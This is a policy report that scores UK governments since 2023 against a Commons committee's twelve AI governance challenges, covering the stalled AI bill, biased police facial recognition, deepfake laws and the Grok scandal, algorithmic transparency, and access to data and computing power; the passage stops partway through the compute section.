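# The twelve challenges of AI governance set by a House of Commons committee in 2023, scored against what UK governments did

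## The August 2023 report and the AI bill it asked for

On 31 August 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a group of eleven members of Parliament, published *The governance of artificial intelligence*, an interim report written while it was still taking evidence. The committee named twelve challenges that any system for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would have to meet, and urged the government to bring in a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" within months. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, and Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, both Labour, have led governments since then. By early December 2026 none of those governments had introduced a law dedicated to AI.

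### The committee, the white paper and the list

A select committee is a small cross-party group of MPs that monitors one area of government. This one examined the spending, administration and policy of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Select committees can call for documents, question ministers and experts in public, and publish recommendations. They cannot make law, and ministers do not have to follow their recommendations, but the government is expected to reply within two months. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reported that deadline for a later committee's proposals on AI.

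Greg Clark, a Conservative and former cabinet minister, chaired the committee. Its other members were five Conservatives, four Labour MPs and one from the Scottish National Party, so Sunak's party held the majority on a committee that would soon disagree with him. The committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and gathered more than 100 written submissions and heard 24 witnesses. The members had ChatGPT write the first paragraph of the report and said so in the second.

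Much of the committee's report responded to the government's March 2023 white paper, "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation". Ministers proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new law. The existing regulators of each field would apply five principles to AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it put right. A central government team would support the regulators by tracking risks, looking for gaps and running test schemes. The committee called this sectoral approach a sensible starting point, but it doubted that the approach could keep up with the technology and thought that resolving all twelve challenges might need stronger central coordination.

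In the committee's sense, the twelve are these:

1. Bias: AI can bring in or keep alive biases that society will not accept.
2. Privacy: AI can identify people and put their personal information to uses that the public does not want.
3. Misrepresentation: people can use AI to make material that deliberately falsifies what someone did, thinks or is like.
4. Access to data: the most powerful AI needs very large datasets, and few organisations hold them.
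5. Access to compute: powerful AI also needs a great deal of computing power, which is likewise in few hands.
6. Black box: some AI systems cannot explain their results, which makes transparency rules hard to satisfy.
7. Open source: open code may help transparency and innovation, while closed code may concentrate market power but make harms easier to regulate.
8. Intellectual property and copyright: some AI draws on other people's work, so policy must settle the rights of those who made it, and the state must see those rights enforced.
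9. Liability: when a third party does harm with AI, policy must settle whether the developer or provider is liable for any of it.
10. Employment: AI will disrupt jobs, and policymakers must foresee the disruption and manage it.
11. International coordination: AI is a global technology, so countries must build the rules for it together.
12. Existential: some people think AI a major threat to human life, and if they may be right, governance has to protect national security.

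The committee meant all twelve challenges as demands, although several read like observations about the technology and the employment challenge contains a prediction. In paragraph 44 it described them as challenges that AI governance "must meet", and it required the government to set out how it would address each one, both in its reply to the committee and in its response to the consultation on its white paper.

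The government replied on 16 November 2023, about two weeks past the usual deadline. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, *Governance of AI Report*, ministers agreed with the twelve challenges. They tied many of them, including bias, liability and copyright, to risks from large general-purpose models, then listed what they had already done: the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that month, the declaration that came out of it, a taskforce on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and a new AI Safety Institute to test such models. The government appears to have answered many challenges at once with the same set of initiatives. If Wiggin's account reflects the full reply, the government accepted the list without doing what paragraph 44 had asked.

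### Three tests

The government's own answer is a poor guide to how it did on each challenge, so this report applies the same three tests to all twelve: whether the government stated a policy on the challenge; whether it acted, by passing a law, spending money or setting up an institution; and whether the problem, as the committee worded it, got smaller. A challenge is "met" if it passes all three tests, "partly met" if it passes one or two, and "not met" if it passes none.

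A few paragraphs in a policy paper are enough to pass the first test, so "not met" is a severe verdict, and "partly met" ranges from a bare statement of intent to a serious programme that has not yet worked. The third test is the hardest, and it depends on the wording of each challenge. On access to compute, for example, the committee complained that few organisations had enough computing power. A large public supercomputer counts as action, but the problem shrinks only if more organisations can build powerful AI. Where a government dropped a policy and a later one restored it, the score reflects the position in December 2026 and the text notes the reversal.

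### Why the committee wanted a bill

The argument for legislation takes up three paragraphs of the interim report, 105 to 107, and has four premises.

The committee's argument for a bill had four premises. The first was the government's own commitment. Ministers had written in the white paper that they expected, "when parliamentary time allows", to place a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the five principles. Regulators would have to take the principles into account when making decisions, but would not have to follow them. Only Parliament can impose such a duty, so the committee reasoned that this commitment alone called for a bill. Second, the session of Parliament opening in November 2023 would be the last before a general election. Third, if that session passed without a bill, new legislation was unlikely to take effect until late 2025, nearly three years after the white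 paper. Fourth, three years without a statute would leave room for laws made elsewhere, above all the European Union's AI Act, to become the standard. That forecast belongs with the international coordination challenge.

The first three premises proved correct, though the first did little to help the committee. A statutory duty did need a statute, but the committee had assumed that ministers still wanted the duty, and within months they were arguing that regulators could manage without it. The committee was also right about the calendar, as Sunak called the election for 4 July 2024 and no further session opened before it. The forecast of late 2025 was too optimistic. The new government had almost eighteen months before that date, but a dedicated AI law was still only a plan in December 2026, three years and eight months after the white paper.

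Michelle Donelan, then secretary of state for science, rejected the committee's timetable and told the committee that a law takes about a year to pass on average. The session that opened in November 2023 lasted little more than six months, so a bill that took the average time would probably have fallen when Parliament dissolved. A one-clause bill, the sort Clark had in mind, might well have passed.

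### Three things called "an AI bill"

Much of the argument since 2023 has been at cross purposes, because "an AI bill" can mean any of three quite different laws.

The smallest version of the bill is the due regard duty, which would bind public regulators but place no direct requirements on companies. A law on frontier developers would put binding duties on the few firms that build the most capable models, such as letting the state test a model before release or reporting serious incidents. The largest version is a general AI law that would cover the whole economy and have its own regulator. The EU's act is the best-known example of such broad coverage, and the parliamentary human rights committee's report of September 2026 also leaned towards it. The interim report called for the due regard duty as a minimum and left the rest of the bill open.

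The difference mattered when Donelan gave evidence on 13 December 2023. In the transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Clark repeatedly asks what harm a one-clause bill could do, and how requiring regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles would stifle innovation. Donelan replied that regulators already had to obey the law, that a bill on "just that aspect of AI" would be very peculiar, and that if the government legislated, it would surely want to address other issues too. She said every country would eventually have to legislate, but rushing would help nobody. In effect, she rejected the due regard duty as too narrow and put off broader legislation as premature, without directly answering Clark's question about the harm of a single clause.

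### From one King's Speech to the next

The King's Speech of November 2023, which set out the laws the government planned to pass in the new session of Parliament, contained no AI bill, and Donelan confirmed to the committee that none would come in that session. In February 2024 the Sunak government responded to the white paper consultation. It kept the five principles out of statute, gave regulators £10 million to build up their expertise and asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. It also accepted that the developers of the most capable general-purpose models might eventually need binding rules, whereas ministers' earlier thinking about a future law had focused on regulators.

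Clark's committee ended its inquiry with a final report dated 28 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's official list of the inquiry's publications, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. The report revisited the twelve challenges five weeks before an election. The committee had earlier asked for a bill by a fixed date, but now wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if existing regulators, existing law and developers' voluntary promises proved insufficient. This weaker demand made it easier for a later government to defend its delay.

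Labour won the election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. In its first King's Speech, in July 2024, Starmer's government repeated the aim cautiously, saying it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. In January 2025 the government replied to the committee's final report, agreeing that AI-specific law was required and promising to consult on it. That consultation does not seem to have appeared. Twenty months later, in a letter to the chair of the committee that had taken over the subject, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which suggests that it had neither held a consultation nor drafted a bill.

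The government did move ahead with a bill on a different subject, cyber security. It introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, according to the House of Commons' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill aims to protect the computer systems behind essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Unfinished bills normally lapse when a session ends, but the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 carried this one over into the new session, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's bulletin *Cyber security* (2026).

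By the autumn Burnham was prime minister, and his government had begun to use the bill for AI measures. On 12 October 2026 Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-driven cyber attacks and loss of control, where an AI system acts outside its instructions. He mentioned the reporting of near misses and the proper investigation of AI incidents. The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described a modest purpose, which was to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. The details would follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry.

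Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the same clause very differently. On her account, ministers would get broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers carry out their own tests, with sanctions for those who refused. She also wrote that a foreign developer could fall under the regime as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre relied on its model. Smith opposed the clause, and her reading is the broadest one available. But the two accounts can both be right, because a clause with a narrow stated purpose can still give ministers wide powers. Secondary legislation will determine how far they use them.

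Smith's complaint about procedure is harder to answer. The bill had already passed through the Commons and was at the last stage in the House of Lords for substantive amendments. She expected a single day, 26 October, to be the only real chance to examine the clause. The committee had wanted a short AI bill that Parliament could debate separately. Three years later the government proposed powers over AI developers as a late addition to a cyber security bill. These powers come closest to a law on frontier developers, but by Smith's description they apply to a developer only where an essential service depends on its model.

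The committee's successor, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, did not think this was enough. Chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, it published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026 and called for an AI Safety Bill and a regulator. As in 2023, a committee with a majority from the governing party was asking the government to legislate. *Guardrails for growth* says the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and it lists ten gaps. The remedies it discusses include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. That duty would go well beyond the due regard duty of 2023, and the call for a regulator adds part of a general AI law.

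Burnham gave his answer on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the select committee chairs who question the prime minister, as Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. He wants international principles first, and proposes to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to win agreement on what he calls the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) also mentioned plans for cyber security reviews and legislation, so he has not ruled out new laws altogether. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported two days later that dedicated AI law would come after the international agreement.

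### The case for waiting

Ministers have had real arguments for holding off on legislation. In July 2023, before the interim report came out, Sunak told the Liaison Committee that the government could probably do much of the work without primary legislation, and that the first priority was to get access to the models and evaluate their safety. Donelan later argued that legislation would be too slow. She expected the next generation of models within six months, so a law that took a year would arrive after them, whereas the taskforce set up in 2023 had already become an institute able to test them.

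This argument has held up well on its own terms. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical specialists, and in October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that they were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. None of this required a statute. But Sunak made the claim only for "at least the initial stages", and his successors have extended it for three more years. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee objected that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about the model's safety. Narayan's statement gives this objection some support, because he told the House that officials had spent the previous few weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to "retain access" to unreleased models. An institute with a legal right of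 access would have had less to negotiate, although British law would still be hard to enforce against a company in California.

The second argument rests on the strength of existing regulators. Donelan said that AI is used in every sector, so a single AI regulator would duplicate the work of the others and take years to set up. Witnesses from Google and Microsoft had also told the committee that they liked an approach based on principles. But ministers knew little about whether the regulators could cope, and had admitted in the white paper that some had limited capacity and little access to AI expertise. The committee therefore asked for a gap analysis of the regulators' resources and legal powers. When Clark pressed for it in December 2023, Donelan said that her department had not done one "as formally" as he meant and was looking at the matter continuously. Sarah Munby, her most senior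 official, said that officials were going through the regulators systematically and that most already had the legal powers they needed. That may have been true, but neither she nor Donelan would commit to publishing the analysis, so Parliament and the public could not check it.

The longest-lasting argument against an AI law is that it would harm growth. Donelan feared that legislating early would stifle innovation, and she pointed to unease about the EU's act among its own member states. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. She takes this as a warning against more regulation. But the UK had no AI law when its delays occurred, so such a law cannot have caused them. If the EU's AI Act caused the whole difference between the two figures,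 which is a generous assumption, a general AI law would lead developers to delay or withhold four more releases in every hundred. A due regard duty places no obligation on developers, so it should affect far fewer.

Some critics doubt that the delay reflects a considered case for waiting. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. The record fits that description at least as well as it fits a deliberate strategy. Sunak's ministers wanted to understand the risks before they legislated, Starmer's agreed that a law was required but did not produce one, and Burnham's want other countries to agree first. Each reason is respectable on its own, but a government waiting for something specific could have said what would end the wait. Neither Sunak's government nor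 Starmer's set such a condition for a dedicated AI law. Burnham's did, but it tied the law to an agreement that depends on the rest of the G20.

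## Bias, privacy, misrepresentation and unexplained decisions

Four of the twelve challenges concern harm that AI already does to particular people, and British law on discrimination, data protection and crime covers much of it. If existing laws and regulators can manage AI without an AI bill, the government should have made the most progress here. The main outside audit, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), came out in September 2026. The committee of MPs and peers held ten hearings, read more than 70 written submissions and concluded that the law largely does not protect people from AI.

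### Bias

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that AI models reproduce human prejudices because they learn from datasets that people compile. Its examples of bias included recruitment tools that link women's names to traditionally female jobs, and racial bias in insurance pricing. Its most detailed evidence concerned police facial recognition, because the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, had measured the errors.

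Facial recognition software takes measurements of a face in a picture, compares them with the measurements of faces on file and gives each pair a similarity score. The face-match threshold is the score at which the software reports a possible match. A low threshold helps police miss fewer of the people they want, but it also produces more false matches. If the software tends to give higher scores to pairs of different black people than to pairs of different white people, lowering the threshold adds false matches mostly for black people.

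Tony Mansfield of NPL told the committee in 2023 that the Metropolitan Police's software began to show a bias against black men and women at low thresholds, though he believed the force was using higher settings. The campaign group Big Brother Watch said the risk of bias arose below 0.6 and that the force had often used lower settings in 2017 and 2018. Those settings were about five years old by then, but the system's fairness evidently depended on a threshold that the police chose themselves.

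In its final report of May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted government and regulators to require independent testing of AI before deployment. It also wanted developers and deployers to publish statistics on bias in their systems' outputs, much as companies publish their pay gaps. No UK government has imposed either rule across the economy.

The next official results, for a different system, were far worse. After a crime, police forces across the UK compare a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. NPL measured how often a search returned a match for someone who was not in the database. At a low threshold, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people (about 100 times the rate for white people) and 5.5% for black people. Among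 black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

The Home Office admitted the problem in December 2025, The Guardian reported in *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025). Police leaders had known since September 2024, according to the online magazine DESIblitz. They first raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias, but forces complained that they were getting fewer suspects and got the lower setting restored. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that gave a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. That is a serious loss for detectives. Police leaders already knew which groups would bear the extra errors when forces asked for the lower setting, though officers are supposed to check a match before they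 act on it.

The Home Office's main remedy was new software. Its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) describes NPL's evaluation of an Idemia algorithm for a planned national matching service. The department said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. That is a weaker claim than no bias, because a test can miss a small difference. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reported that further testing would follow early in 2026. Ministers also asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review how police use the technology. The new software will also have a threshold, which police may again want to lower.

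The Metropolitan Police counted only ten false alerts from its live facial recognition cameras, which use different software, in the year to September 2025, but eight involved black people. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate, though they give no reason to think the problem has gone.

UK governments have partly met the bias challenge. By early 2024 ministers had promised to work on bias with the equality and data protection regulators, and they have since paid for tests and better software. They fail the third test. Police forces went back to a setting that police leaders knew to be biased, and in 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the risks of AI remain particularly acute for minorities. One of its examples was the profiling of prisoners.

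### Privacy

Live facial recognition is a good test of the privacy challenge because the cameras scan everyone who walks past and compare each face with a watchlist. By the time Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023, her force had used the technology six times that year, including at the coronation of King Charles III. The cameras had raised four alerts, all correct, and police had made two arrests.

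According to its annual report on the technology, the force used the cameras 203 times in the year to September 2025, scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests. Chiswick's figure covered only the first months of 2023, so the totals are not directly comparable, but the rate rose from roughly one deployment a month to almost four a week. In the police's defence, each deployment now leads to nearly five arrests, whereas in early 2023 it took three deployments to produce one, though they still scan more than 3,000 faces for every arrest.

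The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee advised regulators to publish detailed guidance on balancing privacy against the benefits of AI, and to punish or prohibit uses that got the balance wrong. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, had already said that facial recognition must be proportionate to its purpose. By November 2026, a new Information Commission had replaced the ICO, whose code of practice on AI was still awaited, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026).

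Ministers decided that guidance was not enough for the police. The Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework in December 2025 and published the outcome on 4 November 2026 in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog, which would also oversee police use of future technologies. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the Police Reform Bill would contain the rules for England and Wales, and businesses would have a separate code. The biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner supported the plan but wanted Parliament to define the safeguards.

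The Scottish government, by contrast, wants to be sure that police use of facial recognition is lawful before any deployment begins, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). The article described England and Wales as having rolled the technology out in a "legal vacuum". That is an overstatement, since even Big Brother Watch, a critic of the technology, told the 2023 inquiry that human rights, data protection and equality law all protected the individual. But no act of Parliament sets out when police may scan a crowd, and the Home Office proposed one only after mass scanning had become routine in London.

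In October 2026 the Home Office extended the technology beyond crime by setting out a policy for using live facial recognition in administrative immigration enforcement, as The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reported. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in the UK, warned that mistakes in official records could cause the cameras to flag the wrong people. More accurate software would not prevent this, because the error would be in the watchlist.

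Until 2026, privacy law also generally barred organisations from leaving a decision based on personal data entirely to software if it had a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions applied if the person consented, a contract required it or the law specifically authorised it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations have been free since February 2026 to automate most such decisions, provided that they tell the person, hear any objection and offer human review and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

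This went against the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had said that trained humans should always review algorithmic decisions of this kind and that the people affected should be able to challenge them. The act kept the right to challenge but required people to ask for a human review. Its safeguards apply only to "solely" automated decisions, in which no human takes a meaningful part, so an organisation that has a clerk approve whatever the software recommends may argue that they do not apply. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for clearer and stronger rules, and said that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not meaningful involvement.

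The privacy challenge is partly met. Ministers have a policy and have passed a law, although the law loosened the rules on automated decisions. The growth in police scanning does not by itself decide the third test, because the committee's wording refers to what the public wants, and many people may want the police to catch wanted offenders this way. But police use has grown enormously while Parliament has not yet settled the limits.

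### Misrepresentation

In 2023, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was worried about several kinds of misrepresentation. Paul Fleming, the head of the actors' union Equity, told it how images of a politician could be turned into a video of a speech that never took place. The committee also cited a fake video in which Martin Lewis, a consumer champion, appeared to recommend an investment, and noted that a cloned voice might get past a bank's telephone security check. The law has since treated sexual, fraudulent and political fakes differently.

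Ministers have done the most about sexual deepfakes. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence, from January 2024, to share an intimate image of someone without consent, even a fake one. Making a fake was still legal. Sunak's government added an offence of creating one to its Criminal Justice Bill, but the bill fell when he called the election. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had foreseen this and asked the next government to introduce similar provisions as soon as practicable. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. That offence came into force in February 2026, 21 months after MPs had added the earlier version to Sunak's bill.

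The offence came into force a month too late for the Grok scandal. In January 2026 users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images that appeared publicly on the site. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the company restricted the feature. Ofcom later explained that it could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot. Even if the offence had been in force, police would have had to pursue users one at a time, while a single product made the images in bulk. Ministers had promised in December 2025 to ban tools built to undress people in photographs. Such a ban would target the tools rather than individual users, but Grok was a general chatbot, not built solely for that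 purpose.

No UK government has created a special offence of AI fraud, and none was really needed, because the Fraud Act 2006 already covers lying for gain, including with a cloned voice. The law gives weaker protection to people when someone copies their likeness without defrauding anyone. The government agreed in May 2026 that the law on AI imitations was outdated and planned a consultation on digital replicas, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*.

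British law is least specific about political fakes. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited fake clips of Starmer and of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London. It wanted regulators to fine platforms that were slow to remove election deepfakes and to hold their senior leaders personally liable. Ministers pointed to existing acts on elections, national security and online safety. British laws cover foreign interference, anonymous campaign material and false statements about a candidate's personal character, but none directly forbids a fake in which a politician announces a policy she does not support.

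That gap has so far done less damage than the committee feared. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, counted 16 AI fakes that went viral during the 2024 general election and found no evidence that they had changed the result. Leaving the gap open is also defensible, because a broad law against false political speech would make courts decide whether campaign claims are true. But the 2024 count is weak evidence about the next election, when the tools will be far better.

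Misrepresentation has led to more new criminal law than any of the other three challenges, and the creation offence directly answers the committee's advice. The challenge is still only partly met, because the committee complained that AI had made convincing fakes easy to produce, and the Grok case showed that by 2026 anyone with an X account could make one.

### Black box

The black box challenge covers both explaining how an AI model reached a result and disclosing that an organisation used one. Governments have made more progress on disclosure, which is always possible, even when the organisation cannot explain the result.

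The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard in 2023 that the better a model performs, the harder it tends to be to explain. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt told members that it was "a counsel of despair" to assume future models would be black boxes, and that society should demand more. Nine months later, in its final report, the committee came close to the position Shadbolt had criticised. It advised policymakers to accept that some models will remain unexplainable and to concentrate on testing and verifying their outputs.

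The later evidence on facial recognition partly supports that advice. NPL found the bias in the police database tool by counting its errors, without first needing an explanation of the algorithm. Such testing works well for finding out how a system treats a group, but it is much less useful to a person whose appeal depends on knowing why the system picked her out. The AI Security Institute's tests do not help her either, since they cover frontier AI and not the tools a benefits office or an employer might use.

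The government's main instrument for disclosure is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public form on which an organisation describes an algorithmic tool, including its purpose, the data it uses and the part humans play in the decision. The Sunak government made it compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, and the requirement was later extended to public agencies that deal directly with the public. It covers tools that interact with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. The requirement is government policy, not statute, and does not apply to councils, police forces or private companies.

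Compliance with the standard was poor. By January 2025, nearly a year after it became compulsory, departments and agencies had published only 33 records. Glitch's *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights* reported that the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, had called for better compliance. Glitch, a charity that campaigns against online abuse, welcomed the call but doubted that transparency would achieve much without regulation to support it.

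The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in 2026 that people often do not know when AI is affecting them. According to Rijo, it wants anyone deploying a system with significant effects on people to say that AI is in use and explain fully what it is being used for. This is technically possible because it does not require explaining how the system reaches its decisions.

UK governments have partly met the black box challenge. They have a transparency principle and a disclosure scheme, but the scheme leaves out most organisations that make decisions about people. The models are still as hard to explain as they were in 2023.

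### The government's defence of existing regulators

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' broadest criticism was that people harmed by AI may be unable to get redress. It observed that the law applies mainly when someone deploys an AI system, so responsibility falls more on users than on designers. Regulators cannot test systems before release or stop dangerous ones from being released. The committee wanted a single statutory AI regulator. Rijo reported that it also proposed prior approval for high-risk systems and a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions.

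The government's reply was due on 14 November 2026 and came on 20 November. It defended the existing regulators, as ministers had done all year. At his February hearing, transcribed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan argued that existing laws apply to AI as they do to other technology. In a written answer in March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra cited the Human Rights Act as an existing protection. They had a point, because discrimination can be just as unlawful when an employer uses software to do it, and an equality regulator knows more about discrimination than a new AI regulator would for some years.

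But regulators need resources and information. According to inquiry evidence reported by Computer Weekly, at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, none works on AI alone and money is short. The police database is the most awkward case for the government. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police leaders had by then known about it for about 14 months.

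## Data, computing power, copyright and jobs

Existing regulators have only limited power over who owns the data and computers behind AI, whether musicians get paid when developers train models on their songs, or what happens to office jobs. Those issues mostly require public money or new law, so ministers bear more of the responsibility for the UK's record on them.

### Access to data

Good training data is expensive to produce, and few organisations hold it. Andrew Hopkins, chief executive of the drug discovery firm Exscientia, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023 that 40% of his employees were biologists generating it in the laboratory. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, thought certain developers led the field because of the data they held. It wanted a law giving researchers access to the big technology companies' data.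 Parliament has since passed a much narrower law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets ministers open online platforms' data to researchers, but only for studies of online safety.

In its final report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to act against abuses of market power by fining companies or restructuring mergers. It also suggested a National Data Bank, through which AI startups could use anonymised data from public bodies such as the NHS and the BBC.

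In May 2023 the CMA began reviewing the market for foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products are built. By April 2024 it had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology companies. It examined five deals, including Microsoft's with OpenAI, and stopped none of them. Four fell outside its merger powers. The CMA concluded that the fifth, in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller developer called Inflection, did not threaten competition.

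Merger law was poorly suited to this because the big companies were mostly buying influence rather than whole firms. A 2024 act gave the CMA a better tool by letting it set rules of conduct for the most powerful digital companies. The CMA brought Google's search business under that regime in October 2025, and in January 2026 it proposed a rule letting publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI summaries. The rule would help publishers bargain, but it would not give rival developers any of Google's data.

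Labour's 2024 manifesto promised a National Data Library, which closely resembled the committee's data bank. In January 2025 the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, recommended quickly opening at least five valuable public datasets. A year later the library still consisted of pilot projects, such as preparing Met Office weather records and the National Archives' legal documents for use in AI. Health data will go through a separate service, for which the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, promised up to £600 million. There is little sign yet that a startup can get the kind of data the committee had in mind from the library.

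The data challenge is partly met. Ministers have a policy, backed by funding and a stronger competition law, but a few firms' hold on the largest datasets is as strong as it was in 2023. Opening public data can only partly address this. A weather archive is very useful for building a forecasting model, but it cannot replace a record of what billions of people search for and click on.

### Access to compute

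Only the richest developers can afford large-scale compute. Nigel Shadbolt told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023 that university researchers risked being left behind as computing requirements grew. Ministers had already announced a very large supercomputer and a separate set of machines for AI research. In 2024 the committee welcomed both but complained that nobody had explained how researchers and startups would get access. It asked for an action plan, a study of a National Compute Cluster and the publication of terms of access.

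In October 2023 Sunak's government chose the University of Edinburgh to host an exascale supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, and promised £800 million for it. Starmer's government cancelled it in August 2024, along with £500 million for AI computing, and said that the Conservatives had never budgeted for either. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for it. In June 2025 Starmer's ministers reversed their decision and awarded Edinburgh £750 million.

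EPCC, the centre that will run the machine, began looking for a supplier at the end of July 2026 (EPCC 2026). It expects to announce the winner in early 2027 and start the service in the first quarter of 2028. Builders completed the frame of the extended computer hall in September, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, called the country's slow progress disappointing but said the delay had given scientists time to adapt their software to this type of machine. UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, closed the old national supercomputer, ARCHER2, in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement arrives. Parsons called that decision inexplicable.

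Edinburgh's machine will also serve all of science, from aircraft engineering to flood defences, so it will only partly relieve the shortage of computing power for AI. The AI Research Resource, the government's set of machines for AI research, has done more to relieve it. Its main computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened in full in July 2025 with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. Dawn, at Cambridge, is much smaller, with about 1,000 Intel processors installed in late 2023. In January 2026 ministers announced £36 million to make the Cambridge facility six times as powerful. The government aims to expand the whole resource twentyfold between 2025 and 2030.

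That is a big increase for British researchers, but the leading companies have been adding computing power too. When Isambard-AI opened, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia chips of a similar generation at its site in Memphis, roughly 37 times as many. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found in 2025 that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers was doubling every nine months. At that pace they would become about a hundred times as powerful in five years, while the British resource would become twenty times as powerful if it hit its target, so the gap would be five times as wide as in 2025. The pace may well slow, but the gap would keep widening unless each doubling took at least about 14 months.

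At a July 2026 hearing of the Business and Trade Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026), Narayan, a government minister, said that the UK did not have the compute it required and that the United States had 75% of the world's data centre capacity. He defended the AI growth zones, where the government speeds up planning and permits for data centres, saying they had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment with very little public money. He also said he had negotiated for 100,000 advanced chips to come to the UK.

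A data centre in Wales does not widen access if an American company owns it and decides who can use it. Liam Byrne, who chaired the hearing, put to Narayan a complaint by Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, that the zones gave American companies cut-price electricity. Narayan answered that Britain had to buy foreign chips now to build its own industry on top of them. He wanted Britain to be making chips for its own data centres within three to five years. Three months before the hearing, Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had told the Business and Trade Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that British AI policy amounted to a series of deals with big technology companies. He thought that people with an interest in selling infrastructure dominated the advice ministers received.

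The government has started to pay for computing power. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) reported a plan in June to support British AI startups. Stan (2026), in *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*, called the £1.1 billion an AI Hardware Plan and gave 2030 as the date for a supercomputer.

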